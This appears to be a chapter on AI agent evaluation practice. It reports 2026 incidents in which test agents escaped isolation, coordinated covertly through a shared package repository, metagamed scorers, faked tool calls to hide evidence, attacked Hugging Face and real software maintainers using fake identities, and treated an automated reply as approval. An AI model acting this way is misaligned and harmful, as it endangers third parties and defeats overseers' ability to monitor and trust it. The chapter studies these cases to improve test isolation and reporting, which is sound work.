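Tests of capable agents can also harm people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified software vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

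METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software through the same package repository. Some agents noticed traces of others in the repository and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

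Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of an error in the benchmark: the vulnerability they had to use couldn't give them access. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted those flags and passed, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who hadn't used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check. The agents looked for ways to get around it anyway, and METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The agents did a great deal of metagaming, and it made them behave worse.

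The agents also interfered with the evidence by faking tool calls, which METR found in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In one, the agent appeared to run a harmless command, but a different command ran instead. The cases METR found were small tests of the technique, but METR couldn't rule out other cases that were better hidden.

METR's account has limits too. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and couldn't run the main model involved. A small fraction of the agents' activity was missing from the data. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR reports that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

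The affected part of the benchmark was useless as a measurement. Treating the 1,200 agents as independent would have been a serious error, since they shared solutions, divided up the work and sometimes sacrificed their own tasks for the group.

### 122 runs on the live internet

Later that month, AISI discovered a similar problem in its own testing. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it ran them with internet access and without the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous hacking activity). In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

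| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

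The overall rate of 8% isn't very useful. The rate for Mythos 5 alone was 21%, but the nine runs weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity.

It's also unclear what the agents understood. OpenAI points out that the prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but nobody had told them how they could use the open internet. In some runs, an error in AISI's prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without leaving the intended scope, but agents with the correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way. AISI hasn't established when the agents knew they were dealing with real people.

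### Isolating the test

In both incidents, the evaluators relied partly on the agents not using a route that was open to them. An evaluator should assume that an agent will try every route and make sure that none leads to anyone who hasn't agreed to take part. For the office assistant, this means using a mock booking service and invented colleagues, with no working email account. For the delivery robot, it means having an emergency stop and keeping bystanders out of the first trials.

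Evaluators should check shared services as carefully as the internet connection. The ExploitGym agents communicated through a package repository, which most evaluators would consider routine infrastructure. Giving each run its own copy of such a service, and deleting it afterwards, prevents agents from communicating through it and keeps the runs independent. The official log should be stored where the agent can't write to it, and a separate system should record commands where they run, in case the agent replaces one command with another.

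AISI's security staff discovered the live-internet attack through unusual outgoing traffic several days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute has since decided to add monitoring that can block actions during a run, require a justification for any internet access, and check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. Requiring a reference solution that works from the agent's starting position would have exposed the impossible tasks in advance. An evaluator who uses an impossible task to see whether the agent gives up honestly needs especially tight isolation.

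These precautions make tests less realistic, which can increase evaluation awareness. For example, a mock internet with a few dozen pages is safer than the real one but easier for an agent to recognise as a test. When agents can attack computer systems, evaluators should accept this drawback and try to make the simulation more convincing.

AISI recreated a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on, inside a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra's cyber classifiers were off. No real system was at risk, but AISI says the main limitation of its results is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation.

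### Setting the pass mark

A stricter pass mark reduces false passes but increases false fails, unless the evaluator also adds runs.

The earlier test of 240 runs was meant to distinguish a bad robot that fails 5% of the time from a good one that fails 2% of the time. In this example, one in five candidate robots is bad, and a false fail causes the owner a loss of 1 unit, such as a month's delay. The last two columns give the expected loss per candidate if a false pass causes a loss of 10 units or 100.

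| Failures allowed | Bad robots that pass | Good robots that fail | Cost if a false pass costs 10 | Cost if a false pass costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7% | 53% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 4% | 21% | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 15% | 5% | 0.34 | 3.01 |

If a false pass does ten times as much harm as a false fail, the best of these rules allows six failures. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the best rule allows only four, even though more than half of the good robots fail under it. The same test result can therefore justify releasing a robot that carries letters and holding back one that carries medicines.

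Another reason to set the pass mark before the test is that someone who has already promised the robot to a customer will find it easy to argue, after seven failures, that seven was always acceptable.

A threshold also needs a rule for inconclusive evidence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability that requires stronger safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it tightened its controls without waiting for proof. It later concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. By then, the model had built an attack that broke out of a web browser's protections when someone opened a file, among other things. Taking precautions before the evidence is conclusive makes sense when wrongly passing a model could do much more harm than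 a few weeks of unnecessary precautions.

This threshold concerned what the model could do. A developer can set a similar threshold for alignment, such as no more than two unauthorised actions in 1,000 runs of a specified test. But unlike a capability threshold, an alignment threshold depends on how the model is inclined to behave, and a model that recognises the test can meet it by behaving better than it otherwise would.

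### Comparing a model with its predecessor

It's often unclear what failure rate would be acceptable in a test that deliberately makes misbehaviour tempting. Developers therefore compare the new model with the previous one under the same conditions. In several of OpenAI's tests, Astra did much better than Sol:

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Retrying a refused command or getting around the refusal | 5% | 0% |
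| Warnings | Working around a barrier, such as an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Planted target | Attacking an easier target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions from other agents | 52% | 0% |

AISI's simulation gave the opposite ranking. Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Socket, a software security company, criticised OpenAI for omitting the independent findings from its launch announcement, although the system card described them.

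Both sets of results could be correct. AISI counted completed attacks, which took skill because the agent had to find suitable software, write malicious code, create identities and persuade a reviewer. Sol may have tried more often than it succeeded, so the share of runs with an attempted attack would be a better measure of willingness. The situations were also different. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack. Astra may respect an explicit refusal more reliably than Sol and still be more willing to try a new workaround after earlier attempts fail.

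Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A user might see asking for permission as an improvement, but only if the model waits for a real answer. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed local systems, Astra still completed some attacks.

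Sample size also matters here, and Help Net Security gives percentages but no run counts. The percentages would fit 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol in 48 runs each, though other totals are possible. With those counts, the 95% intervals would be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so the difference between them would be fairly clear. The difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 would be unclear, since a model with no attacks in 48 runs could still have a true rate of about 6%.

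Comparisons also favour the new model if the developer built the test around the old model's failures. OpenAI acknowledges this for its jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to break earlier models' safeguards. The planted-target test likewise came after the Hugging Face incident, in which Sol took part. The incident is a good reason to run the test, but Sol's 55.4% is a poor baseline for judging how much safer Astra is in general. A fairer comparison would add situations the developer chose without knowing how either model behaved in them.

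### Shelving one model and releasing the next

Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Alignment tests should make such decisions possible, because a developer that releases on schedule whatever the results isn't really using them. But without the failure rate, the pass mark and the results for GPT-6 Astra on the same tests, an outsider can't tell whether the new model was worse than the one already on sale or whether OpenAI had raised its standard.

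OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, going by the date in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI told the press that this version had stricter protections against dangerous cyber requests and that users needed extra vetting for wider access. The release doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 stays within its scope better than GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have improved the model's behaviour, relied more on the protections around it, or both.

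In early December, AISI published results for GPT-6.2 on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 took control of the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had asked for the attack and ran it without internet access, so the test measured capability, not alignment. The result still matters for release decisions, because wrongly passing a model on an alignment test can lead to more harm if the model can do more damage.

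Zero Energy also shows how much a result depends on the set-up. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and the goal was narrow. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

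Press coverage can omit such details. TRT Haber reported that GPT-6.2 solved the challenge in 5 hours and 18 minutes for $50, while Help Net Security reported medians of 15.4 hours and $168. The lower figures presumably come from an unusually fast run.

### What a report has to state

To judge a test, a reader needs to know which agent the evaluator tested and under what conditions, what counted as a failure, and how the test related to training. The reader also needs the number of runs, the scoring method and its error rate, any signs of evaluation awareness, and the decision rule. The table applies this list to the tests in OpenAI's system card of whether Astra obeys restrictions, including the blocked-command and planted-target tests.

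| What a reader needs | What OpenAI provides for these tests |
|---|---|
| Agent and conditions | Results at maximum reasoning effort, without the protections that surround the released model |
| Definition of failure | Clear descriptions, such as retrying a blocked command |
| Relation to training | Two tests built after training; no training environments built to target the planted-target test, though training penalised cheating in general |
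| Choice of environments | A statement that the planted-target test uses the hardest tasks and only two planted services |
| Runs and uncertainty | Percentages, but no run counts in the text |
| Evaluation awareness | A separate section on metagaming, and a warning to read the results alongside it |
| Decision rule | No pass mark in the descriptions of the tests |
| Limits of the claim | An explicit warning that zero observed failures doesn't prove reliability elsewhere |

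This is better than many published evaluations, particularly on the relation to training. Its most serious gap is that it doesn't report the number of runs. Astra never attacked the planted targets, but no failures in 3,000 runs would support a much stronger claim than no failures in 30.

The test conditions also affect how large the improvement looks. In simulated workplaces, 18.8% of Sol's runs and 3.4% of Astra's had a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, when the models had no instructions about asking for confirmation. With those instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without the instructions, but less than three times with them. The second comparison is more relevant to users because its conditions are closer to those of the product.

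A drop in flagged misbehaviour can reflect weaker detection as well as better behaviour. In the simulated deployment on employees' coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. OpenAI identified these cases by judging the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reveal less than Sol's. If the judge caught 80% of Sol's violations but only 38% of Astra's, flags would fall by roughly the same amount even if both models misbehaved equally often. A detection gap that large may be unlikely, but a smaller one would still exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI could check for this by having people review the actions and reasoning in a sample of each model's unflagged runs.

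A reader can't verify most of these claims from a document. According to The Decoder, METR said after the Hugging Face incident that independent investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. A report should state how much of this access outsiders had and whether the developer could edit their findings.

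Reports also change after publication. Within four weeks of releasing the Astra card, OpenAI had clarified how its alignment tests related to training, corrected health scores affected by a configuration error, and added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests. It recorded these changes in a dated log at the top of the card, so anyone citing a figure from the card should give the date of the version they used.
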